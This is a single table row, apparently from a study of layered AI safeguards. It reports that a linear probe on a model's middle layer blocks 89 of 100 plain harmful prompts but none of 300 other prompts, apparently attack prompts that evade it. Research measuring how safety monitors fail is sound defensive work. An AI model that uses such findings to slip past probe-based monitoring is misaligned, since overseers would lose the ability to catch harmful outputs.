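| Linear probe on a middle layer (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*) | 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked | None of 300 prompts blocked |
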